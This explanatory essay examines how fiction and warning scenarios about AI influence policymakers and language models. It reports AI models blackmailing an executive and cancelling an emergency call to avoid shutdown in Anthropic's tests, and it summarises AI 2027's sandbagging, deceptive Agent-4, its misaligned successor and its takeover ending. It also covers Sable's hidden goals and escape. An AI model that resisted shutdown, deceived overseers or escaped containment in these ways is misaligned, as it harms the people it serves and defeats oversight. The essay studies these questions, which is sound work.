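Kaplan says he used interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. His article doesn't specify which of these supports the exchange with Vessey, and people often embellish a good anecdote over thirty years. Later versions don't necessarily add evidence; MEL Magazine, for instance, repeats Kaplan's description of the meeting.

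The CIA note accompanies an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The note describes a small working group that Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had set up to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film. The official who wrote the note said that including computers significantly changed the policy's scope and that the NSA's new role was controversial.

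Both the date and the addition of computers fit Kaplan's account, but the film isn't mentioned in the note, the draft or the published text of the final directive. This omission isn't strong evidence against him, since officials would be unlikely to cite a Hollywood film in a national security document. The directive gives another reason for covering computers, which is that the distinction between computers and telecommunications was starting to disappear.

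### Biden and Mission: Impossible

Forty years later, President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, according to an October 2023 Associated Press report. In the film's opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the AP that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

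On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies developing the most powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government.

Reed was at the screening and spoke around the time Biden signed the order, so his account is in some ways better evidence than an interview given decades later. But he described how the president felt, and didn't attribute any part of the order to the film. He also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard how well AI could clone a voice, which would have worried a politician who hadn't seen the film. The film opened on 12 July 2023, and by 21 July the White House had announced that it was preparing an executive order. The film might have made Biden more determined to finish the order, but it is unlikely to have prompted it.

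Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Stories about AI continued to reach the White House. In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes, date by date, how people might lose control of AI.

### Questions from stories, answers from staff

In Kaplan's account, *WarGames* prompted Reagan to ask a question, and his staff gave him the facts. Biden's case may be similar, though Reed did not report Biden asking a question. Pournelle's council, by contrast, sent answers to a president who hadn't asked for them.

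The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people judge new problems by the examples that come to mind most easily. History offers very few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, he says, so people might get their questions from fiction. One of his cases is a *Financial Times* essay on AI by the investor Ian Hogarth, which referred to *Jurassic Park* and to the shoggoth, a monster from the stories of H. P. Lovecraft. A couple of months after the essay appeared, the British government chose Hogarth to lead its new taskforce on AI, probably for his knowledge of the industry.

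In *The Wrath of Khong*, the American Air Force officer Bryony Slaughter (2024) examined how science fiction from the era of cheap "pulp" magazines affected early military space policy. Her three cases were the ideas of space as a frontier, nuclear apocalypse and human spaceflight. She concludes that science fiction helped policymakers decide what kind of situation they faced, what they might do about it and whether that was morally right. In two of the three cases, it also warned them about the dangers of other options. But it did not help them judge how much was at stake or how likely a policy was to succeed. The *WarGames* story fits this well, because the film made Reagan wonder about a break-in, but he needed Latham to tell him how serious the problem was.

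A sceptic would say that officials mention films to explain decisions their staff were already making. The *WarGames* case provides a good deal of evidence for this view. The Federation of American Scientists' *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (2012) reproduces part of a presidential directive that, seven years before the film, extended protection for communications to defence contractors. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive-97 (NSDD-97), National Security Telecommunications Policy* (1983) is in a file dated 13 June 1983, nine days after Reagan watched *WarGames*, so officials had almost certainly begun that work earlier. Newspapers also reported in the summer of 1983 that real hackers, a group of young people from Milwaukee called the 414s, had broken into computers at places including the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

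Reagan's film log is another reason for caution. It lists more than 300 screenings, including *Return of the Jedi* two days before *WarGames* and, in 1986, *Short Circuit*, a comedy about a military robot that comes to life. (*The Terminator* isn't on the list.) A president who watches so many films and signs so many directives will sometimes see a film shortly before signing something on a similar subject, and people remember that film rather than the hundreds that led to nothing. Reagan's question to Vessey makes a coincidence less likely here, but only if he asked it roughly as Kaplan describes.

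The sceptic's view doesn't fully explain the timing, though. Experts such as Ware had understood the danger for sixteen years without getting a presidential policy on computer security, yet officials added computers to the older policy within months of the film's release. The film probably drew attention to work that specialists already wanted to do, and it may have brought the directive forward or widened its scope. A draft from before June 1983 that already covered computers would strengthen the sceptic's case, while a note passing Reagan's question to the group that met in August would strengthen Kaplan's.

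If presidents get questions from films, they need advisers who can answer them. Vessey needed only a week because the NSA had years of experience breaking into other countries' systems. A president who asked whether something like the Entity could happen would get different answers from different experts, none of whom could point to a superintelligence that anyone had studied. He might then have little except the film to help him imagine what one would do.

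## Stories written to warn about AI: Slaughterbots, AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The films that Reagan and Biden happened to watch were made to entertain, but some researchers and campaigners have written stories to warn officials and voters about a danger they think is real. The writers of these stories, usually called scenarios, claim that each step could actually happen, and they invite readers to check. When Theodore Sturgeon objected that the Moties would have found a way to control their numbers, he could still call the novel engrossing. A similar objection would damage a scenario much more, because its writers would have to defend the step or change their minds.

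### Slaughterbots and the Geneva talks

*Slaughterbots* (2017) is a short film that begins like a product launch. The head of a company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognizes faces and carries a few grams of explosive, enough to kill one person. News reports then describe attacks in which unknown people used swarms of these drones to kill politicians from one party and students who had shared a political video.

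A coalition of AI researchers and campaign groups released *Slaughterbots* in November 2017 (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). Stuart Russell presented it in Geneva at an event during United Nations talks on conventional weapons. At the end of the film, he warns that the technology already exists. He told Gizmodo that ministers and military lawyers were "stuck in the 1950s", arguing about whether a machine can be truly autonomous, while the technology for "scalable weapons of mass destruction" moved ahead. A million rifles are of little use without a million people to fire them, but drones that find their own targets need no operators, so anyone who could afford a million of them could use them all at once.

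Paul Scharre, the former soldier who wondered how the debate would look without the *Terminator* films, replied in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the plot rests on four doubtful assumptions. Governments would have to mass-produce such drones, fail to keep them from terrorists and find no defence against them. The terrorists would also have to be capable of large coordinated attacks. Russell and his colleagues answered that a treaty was needed to prevent mass production. The war in Ukraine has since given each side some support. Cheap drones have killed many soldiers there, but people steer most of them, armies rather than terrorists have them in large numbers, and troops hang nets over roads to stop them.

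The film reached diplomats who were already discussing the subject. DW's *Should 'killer robots' be banned?* (2018) reports that informal talks began in 2014 and became official in 2017. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) records that a group of government experts first met on 13–17 November 2017, the week the film came out, and that on 24 November states agreed to ten more days of talks in 2018. The film may have helped, but states would probably have continued the talks without it. *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, cites press coverage and discussions at think tanks, which show that the film got attention but not that any government changed its position. The Future of Life Institute made a sequel, which CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021) announced ahead of another UN meeting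 in Geneva. States left that meeting without agreeing to negotiate a ban.

### How AI 2027 gets from coding to takeover

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives many dates and numbers, which makes it easier to check than a film. Its main authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecasters Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, with part-time help from Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. His Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as the sequel to a 2021 scenario in which Kokotajlo foresaw American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. For *AI 2027*, the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

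In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. Each system helps to build the next, so the research keeps getting faster:

| Date in the story | System | Speed of research on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times |
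| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

A speed of 1.5 means OpenBrain learns as much in a week as it otherwise would in a week and a half. In March 2027 the company has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its research goes only four times as fast, because somebody still has to choose good experiments and wait for computers to run them. Algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress, and computing power accounts for the rest. If algorithms improve ten times as fast and computing power grows at the same rate as before, overall progress is about five times as fast.

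OpenBrain's systems then become misaligned. The company trains them to succeed at difficult tasks and to follow written principles, including honesty. But the training can reward honesty only where someone can check it, and elsewhere it rewards answers that look honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to do research, gain knowledge and increase its influence, and it regards the principles much as a company regards red tape. Knowledge and influence started as means to other goals, but after enough training the system pursues them for their own sake.

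Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to Agent-4 and it gets better at some safety work, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. By then China, which stole Agent-2 in February, is only two months behind. Someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives politicians excellent advice and controls the evidence they see, rather as the Mediators do for their Masters in *The Mote in God's Eye*. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, get their governments to build vast robot factories and then sign a treaty that replaces both AIs with a joint one. In mid-2030 that system kills almost everyone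 with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle to its factories, not because it hates them.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, then questions isolated copies about their research. Their stories contradict each other, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement has to reason in readable English, so it can't plot without someone noticing, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The president makes up for this by selling most of the rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. By April 2028 the company has a superintelligence that it believes is on its side, though the safety team can't be certain. Humanity survives, and a small committee controls the most powerful technology in history. The authors say they don't recommend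 this path.

One reader at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, greatly admired the scenario but thought only the race ending was realistic. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". Lifland partly agrees. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, he recalled that the team had tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but couldn't make the international politics believable. He counts this as something they learned by writing a story instead of an abstract argument. This result is useful but depends on the assumption that China is close behind. A slow, careful ending would have been much easier to write if OpenBrain had a two-year lead.

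### Where the date came from

Lifland told AXRP that when they began writing AI 2027 in 2024, its timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought there was an even chance of AGI. By the time they published, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was around 2031. Moving the plot by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting, so they mostly left it alone. The title therefore makes the date look more calculated than it was. The detailed forecasts of AI progress that accompany the scenario influenced the spacing of some events, but they mainly explain the reasoning behind it.

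All the forecasters considered 2027 one of the most likely years for the arrival of an AI that could replace the best programmers. But even the most likely year can have a low probability. Someone who gave 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less would call it the most likely year, but would still expect the AI not to arrive that year.

Their forecast starts from a measurement by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR records how long programming tasks take skilled people, then finds the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. Lifland thinks the doublings will eventually come faster still, because a hundred-year task requires nearly the same skills as a five-hundred-year task, and because an AI that beat people at everything would have an unlimited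 time horizon.

This assumption has a large effect on the result. Suppose that the next doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it. The horizon then becomes infinite after

*d* / (1 − *r*) months.

With *d* at four months and *r* at 0.9, the formula gives 40 months. With *r* at 0.95 it gives 80 months, so a small change in a number that nobody can measure well moves the date by more than three years. The formula also doesn't include how capable AI is today. A pseudonymous critic called titotal attacked the original forecast partly on these grounds in June 2025. That forecast gave the accelerating and steady curves a 45% weight each and a slowing one 10%. Lifland set the rate of acceleration mostly by asking himself how hard various jumps in ability would be, and he says one of the method's biggest limitations is that the curve's shape is hard to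 know.

He accepted some of titotal's technical points and changed the model, but rejected the broader argument that such forecasts aren't worth making. He seems right to reject it. People who plan for AI have to assume some date, and others can find mistakes in that assumption only if it is written down.

### The authors' own grades

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo published AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures during 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the story. Most of the descriptive predictions, such as coding agents that impressed people but made frequent mistakes, were on schedule. Some individual results were:

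| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

AI also helped AI researchers less than predicted. One author explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team now thinks it had overestimated how much AI was helping to begin with. He added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

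At 65% of the story's pace, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 become about 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become about 51. The rapid improvement that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjust the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

These grades are not independent, because the people who made the predictions also decided which ones to count and how to combine them. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, so the authors averaged by category and got the lower figure. Another choice made their scenario look more accurate. They compared the growth of METR's time horizon with a typical run of their model that matched the story, and found that it had grown 1.04 times as fast. It had grown only 0.66 times as fast as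 the curve on the graph they originally published, which contained an error. The report includes both figures, so readers can disagree with the choice, but anyone who saw the graph in April 2025 saw the steeper forecast.

The year they graded, 2025, was also the easiest to predict. *AI 2027* itself warns that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. Even perfect predictions of revenue and test results for 2025 would be little evidence of whether a system like Agent-4 would scheme against its makers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly notes that people who expect the same test scores can still disagree about when AI will match humans, because they disagree about how much the tests mean.

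The team kept revising its dates. It pushed back its median for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half in July 2025, and the AI Futures Project published a new model on 31 December. In the AXRP interview, released in August 2026 but recorded earlier, Lifland gave Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2030 and his own as 2035. Kokotajlo still saw a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Lifland added that recent progress might soon bring the dates forward again.

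### Sable's escape

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Most of the book is argument, but the middle part is a story about an AI called Sable. Yudkowsky had told an escape story from the prisoners' point of view in *That Alien Message*, but here humans are the captors who fail to notice the escape.

A company called Galvanic builds Sable with a long memory and lets it reason in an internal code instead of English. Before releasing it, the company runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to work on famous math problems. During the run, Sable discovers that it has goals its makers never intended and finds a way to preserve them through later training. After its release, it copies itself onto computers that Galvanic doesn't control. It steals money and finds people to work for it, some of whom don't know what they are working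 for.

Sable can't kill everyone yet because it needs people to keep the electricity on. Instead, it arranges the release of a virus that gives survivors cancer. Desperate for treatments, people give AI more and more computing power, and robots replace the workers who have died. Eventually Sable makes itself far more intelligent and no longer needs humans, who die as it takes over the planet's resources.

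Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. In chess, for example, it is easy to predict that a champion will beat a beginner but hard to predict the moves. They think the ending of their story is easy to predict if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, but the details are hard, so they don't offer the story as a forecast. They also expect a real superintelligence to find a better plan than two human authors could. The story is meant to help readers who can't imagine how software could hurt anyone see one way it could. It can't show that an AI would want to do so, which they argue in the earlier chapters on the grounds that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose what the systems will want.

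This makes the story almost impossible to refute. A biologist might show that no virus could do what Sable's does, and the authors could fairly answer that a real superintelligence would do something else. But then checking the plot can't test their conclusion either, so a sceptic has to challenge the claims about training. Events can still make particular steps more or less believable. OpenAI's test agents reached the wider internet in July 2026, which supports the idea that a system can get past its containment. Sable's story also depends on a hidden goal that survives training, which nothing in that incident required.

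### Readers in government

JD Vance is the best-documented reader of *AI 2027* in government. His May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat is good evidence that the scenario reached the White House within weeks of publication, but it isn't good evidence that the scenario changed his mind. Douthat asked whether the United States might ever pause AI development, and Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on. In the scenario, the committee members who want to keep using Agent-4 give much the same reason.

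A warning about a race may persuade some readers to speed up. AI 2027 uses the theft of Agent-2 and the two-month lead to show how competition leads people to ignore danger, but an official could conclude from them that America must go faster. In the story, officials are slow to take superintelligence seriously, partly because it sounds like science fiction. Vance evidently did take it seriously, but his answer was still far from the authors' view that the committee should have slowed down.

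### Vividness and the path not written

*AI 2027* gives specific months, vote counts and numbers of robots, and critics worry that readers will mistake this detail for knowledge. Lifland acknowledges that a vague statement is more likely to be true and that adding steps to a story can only make the whole less likely, but a vague statement also gives critics nothing to correct. The authors had to choose some goals for Agent-4 to develop, and he put the chance of those particular goals at perhaps 10% or 20%.

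He also argues that a story made only of the most likely events would mislead people by making the future look unrealistically calm. If a particular kind of shock has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any one month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one such shock over three years is about two in three. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have had too few strange events, even though critics can call each one far-fetched.

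This is a good defence of the plot's small surprises, but it works less well for the ending, which most readers will remember best. Lifland told AXRP that he gives less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI in control of the world would kill everyone, since keeping people alive would take very few of its resources, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Because the race ending shows only the deaths, a reader could easily come away more certain of extinction than the people who wrote it.

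A single detailed story may also crowd out others. The AI 2027 team tried to prevent this by writing two endings, partly to avoid seeming sure of either, and by offering thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios. Lifland found the entries less exciting than he had hoped and saw little good work that built on the original. Many readers focused on the year in the title, and in November 2025 the team added a note saying that it didn't know when AGI would arrive.

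Both endings also leave out the future the authors would prefer. They said in 2025 that their recommendations would come later and look quite different. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Larsen and his co-authors were calling for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

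## Language models trained on stories about AI

Language models learn from the novels, blog posts and film summaries in which people warn each other about AI. Some researchers worry that a model could pick up bad behaviour from a story whose author wanted to prevent it. Much of the debate is about one set of experiments from 2025.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's best-known test is set at an invented company called Summit Bridge. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the scenario, in which an AI that monitors the company's email learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In this role, Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time, often threatened to expose the affair unless he left it running.

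Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, in scenarios of this kind. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers said that leading models normally refused harmful requests but sometimes turned to blackmail or corporate espionage when they couldn't reach their goals ethically. Willison quotes a model's reasons for cancelling an emergency call so that nobody would rescue Kyle, who was fictional, like all the victims. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives blackmail rates of up to 96%, for Opus 4.

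The models often gave an instrumental goal as their reason. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer technical account from Anthropic, quotes a model that had the goal of serving American interests and argued that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". Skynet and HAL also turn on people who want to switch them off. The model might have worked out for itself that staying on would help it pursue its goal, or it might have been continuing a plot that appeared many times in its training data.

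### How a plot could become behaviour

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because their training text portrays AI as behaving badly. To make a chatbot, developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of mostly human-written text, called pretraining data. To predict a story about a ship's computer, the model has to learn how such computers behave in stories.

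The developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant, and tell it that this assistant is an AI. This stage, called post-training, covers a limited range of situations. In an unfamiliar one, such as finding an email about its own replacement, the model may fall back on what usually happens next in text about an AI in that position. If it can send emails, it may send the one an AI in such a story would send, even if it has no wish to survive.

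A simple calculation shows how much the scene could matter. Suppose that 10% of the AI characters in the training text are rebels. Suppose also that a scene with a threatened shutdown and a compromising secret is 30 times as common in texts about rebels as in texts about loyal machines. A model that guesses the character from the scene should give the rebel a probability of

(0.1 × 30) / (0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 1),

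or about 77%. Stories in which an AI learns the secret and leaves it alone would make the scene less typical of rebels. If it were only three times as common in texts about them, the probability would fall to 25%.

Models can turn statements about an AI into behaviour. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes how researchers trained a model on statements that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German and that the company Latent made Pangolin. When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. During training, Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because it had learned from transcripts Anthropic's researchers had published. Those transcripts came from an experiment, so this case is evidence that writing about AI can affect a model, but not that fiction does.

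In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called for experiments to test the hypothesis and urged the leading AI companies to act quickly if the results confirmed it. He told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He finds it suspicious that models misbehave in so many of the ways people had predicted online. But the predictions may simply have been right, or researchers may be finding only the misbehaviour they look for.

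### Anthropic's explanation

In May 2026 Anthropic said the blackmail probably came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Euronews (2026) took this to mean fictional stories and compared Claude to a reader who identifies too strongly with a character. But internet text about evil AI also includes news reports, research papers and essays on AI risk.

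Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. They might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour in safety training, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or gaps in the safety training might have left Claude to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test it worked alone with an email account. They think Claude treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI to do in one.

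They support this with a test in which an AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scenario was named Claude, but much more often when it had a randomly chosen name. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour to the name Claude, so under another name the model relied more on what it had learned about AIs in general.

The researchers then tried to change this general idea. They had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Training on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, which also included documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate run on a smaller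 model, the gains from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for producing the results they want.

None of this proves that dark stories caused the blackmail. Training on good examples could help even a model that had never been trained on bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues say the model's expectations of AI "most likely" came from science fiction, but they don't report testing this by training a model without science fiction.

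Training without stories worked too. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime), Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. Examples that also gave the AI's ethical reasons reduced it to 3%. A much smaller set of chats, in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice, reduced it to about 1%. Explaining why an action is wrong seems to have mattered more than whether the explanation came in a story.

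According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. The scores offer only limited reassurance, because the company had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different situations more often than later models did. Newer models may also recognize when they are being tested. Transformer cites a finding by Redwood Research, a safety organization, that in some evaluations Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested over 80% of the time, while Sonnet 4 had inferred it less than 10% of the time.

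### Varying what a model reads

Training similar models on different text tests the hypothesis more directly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), which is small by current standards.

The researchers trained one model on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative mentions of fictional machines such as HAL, replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. They trained the remaining two on the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents written by other models. One model's extra documents showed AIs behaving badly in risky situations, and the other's showed AIs behaving well.

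The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. They based one on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 plans its successor. The model had to choose between making a successor that shared its developers' goals and making one that shared its own. The extra documents covered the same situations as the questions drawn from articles, but not those drawn from a textbook, which tested whether any effect would spread. The models chose the misaligned option this often before post-training:

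| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The improvement from filtering is good evidence that ordinary writing about AI can make a model behave worse. But the filter removed fact as well as fiction, so nobody can tell how much the fiction contributed. The extra documents about bad AIs had a surprisingly small effect, and none on the textbook questions. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model that scored 51% may have had no consistent preference for misbehaving.

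Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra good examples. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on examples of bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. But when they added bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training.

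The researchers added a kind AI to out-of-copyright stories, giving Huckleberry Finn a "happy and steadfast" AI companion. These stories alone helped little, and far less than documents about AIs making high-stakes decisions. Most of a novel is about other things, and a small model may be unable to apply Huck's adventures to a question about its own shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories, perhaps because they used larger models and had the narrator explain the AI's reasons.

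The experiment has other limits. The questions measured only which answer a model picked, and these models weren't capable of running an email account. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training from different random starting points, though chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same idea on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, a second on 230,000 about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then got reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

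On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. The differences mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores were not significantly different. In chat tests, documents about good AIs and documents about bad AIs usually had similar effects. On the blackmail test, the copy trained on documents about good AIs did better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs, but both did better than the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that text discussing alignment may help regardless of how the AI in it behaves. It also says that its extra text, about 340 million tokens, may have been too little.

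### Other explanations for the blackmail

The tests may have prompted the behaviour because they read like thrillers. Willison notes that Anthropic used the term "Chekhov's gun", after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must later go off. In a real inbox, the affair might be one message among thousands of routine ones. The test put the important facts side by side, and a model that has learned how plots work would predict that somebody uses them. In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Amanda Gefter argues that stories about AIs with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

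The wording of the instructions may also have mattered. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi quotes a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the self-preservation depended on a single line about the AI's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Zvi replies that people will routinely give models such instructions. He is right that this makes the result worth knowing, whatever caused it, and a contrived test can reveal a danger before the same facts appear in someone's real inbox.

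Willison also quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real. A model that was playing along with its testers should have blackmailed less often in those cases. But characters in thrillers also believe that their situation is real, so a model playing one convincingly might write the same thing. The thriller explanation is compatible with self-fulfilling misalignment, since the test could set up a story that the model then finishes the way similar stories in its training text end.

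Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that models learn coercion from human life in general. In their view, blackmail is on a continuum with ordinary bargaining, ultimatums, debt traps and unequal treaties, and is an extreme case because one side has great power over the other and sets the terms. Most writing shows people cooperating, so models usually cooperate. When a model knows a secret and faces an opponent and a threat to its existence, it may reproduce what people have often done in that position.

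If this is right, deleting every story about HAL would make little difference, because a model could learn blackmail from a history book. Tice and colleagues' filtered model offers some support, since it still chose the misaligned option on 31% of article questions after training on very little text about AI. But a small model may also choose badly because it misinterprets the question. The argument by Sornette and colleagues is theoretical and doesn't explain why filtering out AI text helped as much as it did.

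Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to succeed by any means. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, from the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence compared with later training. The group points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, and not like the Terminator. Developers also have models practise on problems and reinforce whatever strategies lead to correct answers. A model could learn from this to treat rules as obstacles, along with anyone about to switch it off. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face while carrying out a task, which fits this explanation better than it fits the plots of most films about AI.

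A Transformer reader who writes science fiction made a related objection. He said that AIs misbehave in fiction and in reality for the same reason, because power and survival are useful for achieving other goals. If so, a good enough planner could come up with blackmail without having read about it.

Kutasov and colleagues reject this kind of explanation partly because their models' behaviour improved during reinforcement learning. But those runs used tasks chosen to teach harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about training that rewards only success. OpenAI's experiment is more relevant because it used mathematics and coding problems without safety training. The models' behaviour improved on every chat test except blackmail, so reinforcement learning remains a possible cause of blackmail, the behaviour in dispute.

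### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could train matched models on four versions of the same text. One version would be complete. In each of the others, neutral text would replace one kind of writing: fiction about dangerous AI, factual writing about dangerous AI, or accounts of human blackmail and coercion. Researchers would then put half the copies of each model through reinforcement learning that rewarded only success.

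All the models would take the Summit Bridge test in its original form and in a version that buried the affair among thousands of dull emails. In another version, the prompt would tell the model that it was a human assistant whom Kyle was about to dismiss. The explanations make different predictions:

| Main cause of the blackmail | What should reduce it most |
|---|---|
| Stories about AI | Removing that fiction, especially when the model plays an AI |
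| The thriller set-up | Burying the affair among dull emails |
| Human conflict in general | Removing accounts of coercion, whether the model plays an AI or a person |
| Reward for success by any means | Leaving out that reinforcement learning |

Several of these causes may contribute, and the full design would measure how much each one adds, but it would be expensive. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips for each of their small models, and a model that could manage an inbox would need far more. Removing coercion from the training data would also mean cutting much of history and literature, which might make the model worse at understanding people in general.

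Researchers could start by comparing how a model behaves when it plays an AI and when it plays a human assistant, since this needs no new training. If the model blackmails Kyle just as often when it plays a human, stories about AI are probably not the main cause.

### Filtering dark stories or adding better ones

Companies can choose what to train on, even though they can't remove stories about murderous machines from the internet. Transformer describes three options: filtering the stories out, labelling them as bad examples, or adding stories about good AIs. It reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problem text. A model trained on labelled stories could learn to recognize bad examples that nobody had labelled.

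The case for filtering is strongest for technical writing about security. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues that a model that had never read about companies' safeguards would have to work out for itself how to defeat them, and might make mistakes that people could catch. His argument applies much more to a paper on how to monitor AI than to *The Terminator*, whose plot would be little help in evading a real company's checks.

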